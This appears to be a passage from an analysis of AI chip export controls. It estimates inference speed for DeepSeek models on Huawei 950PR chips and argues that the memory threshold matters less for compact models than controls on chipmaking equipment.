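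A rough calculation shows why. Spread over 128 950PRs, the model's main weights take up 2.4 GB per chip. Suppose each chip also had to read its own copy of all 16 billion weights used per token, at one byte each, plus the caches of 54 users with 98,000 tokens. Even under this pessimistic assumption, each chip would read only about 20 GB per step, which takes a 950PR 12 milliseconds. Each user would get about 80 tokens a second, while DeepSeek reports 138 on the 950DT. For V4-Pro, which uses three times as many weights per token, the same method gives about 25 tokens a second.

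These figures leave out arithmetic and delays between chips, and DeepSeek still chose the 950DT for its own service. The threshold therefore still covers the memory that matters most for very large models and fast answers, but less of the memory a compact model needs. Lowering it would achieve little because CXMT already makes LPDDR in large amounts. For compact models, the number and speed of processors would become a tighter limit than memory, and the relevant controls are those on chipmaking equipment.
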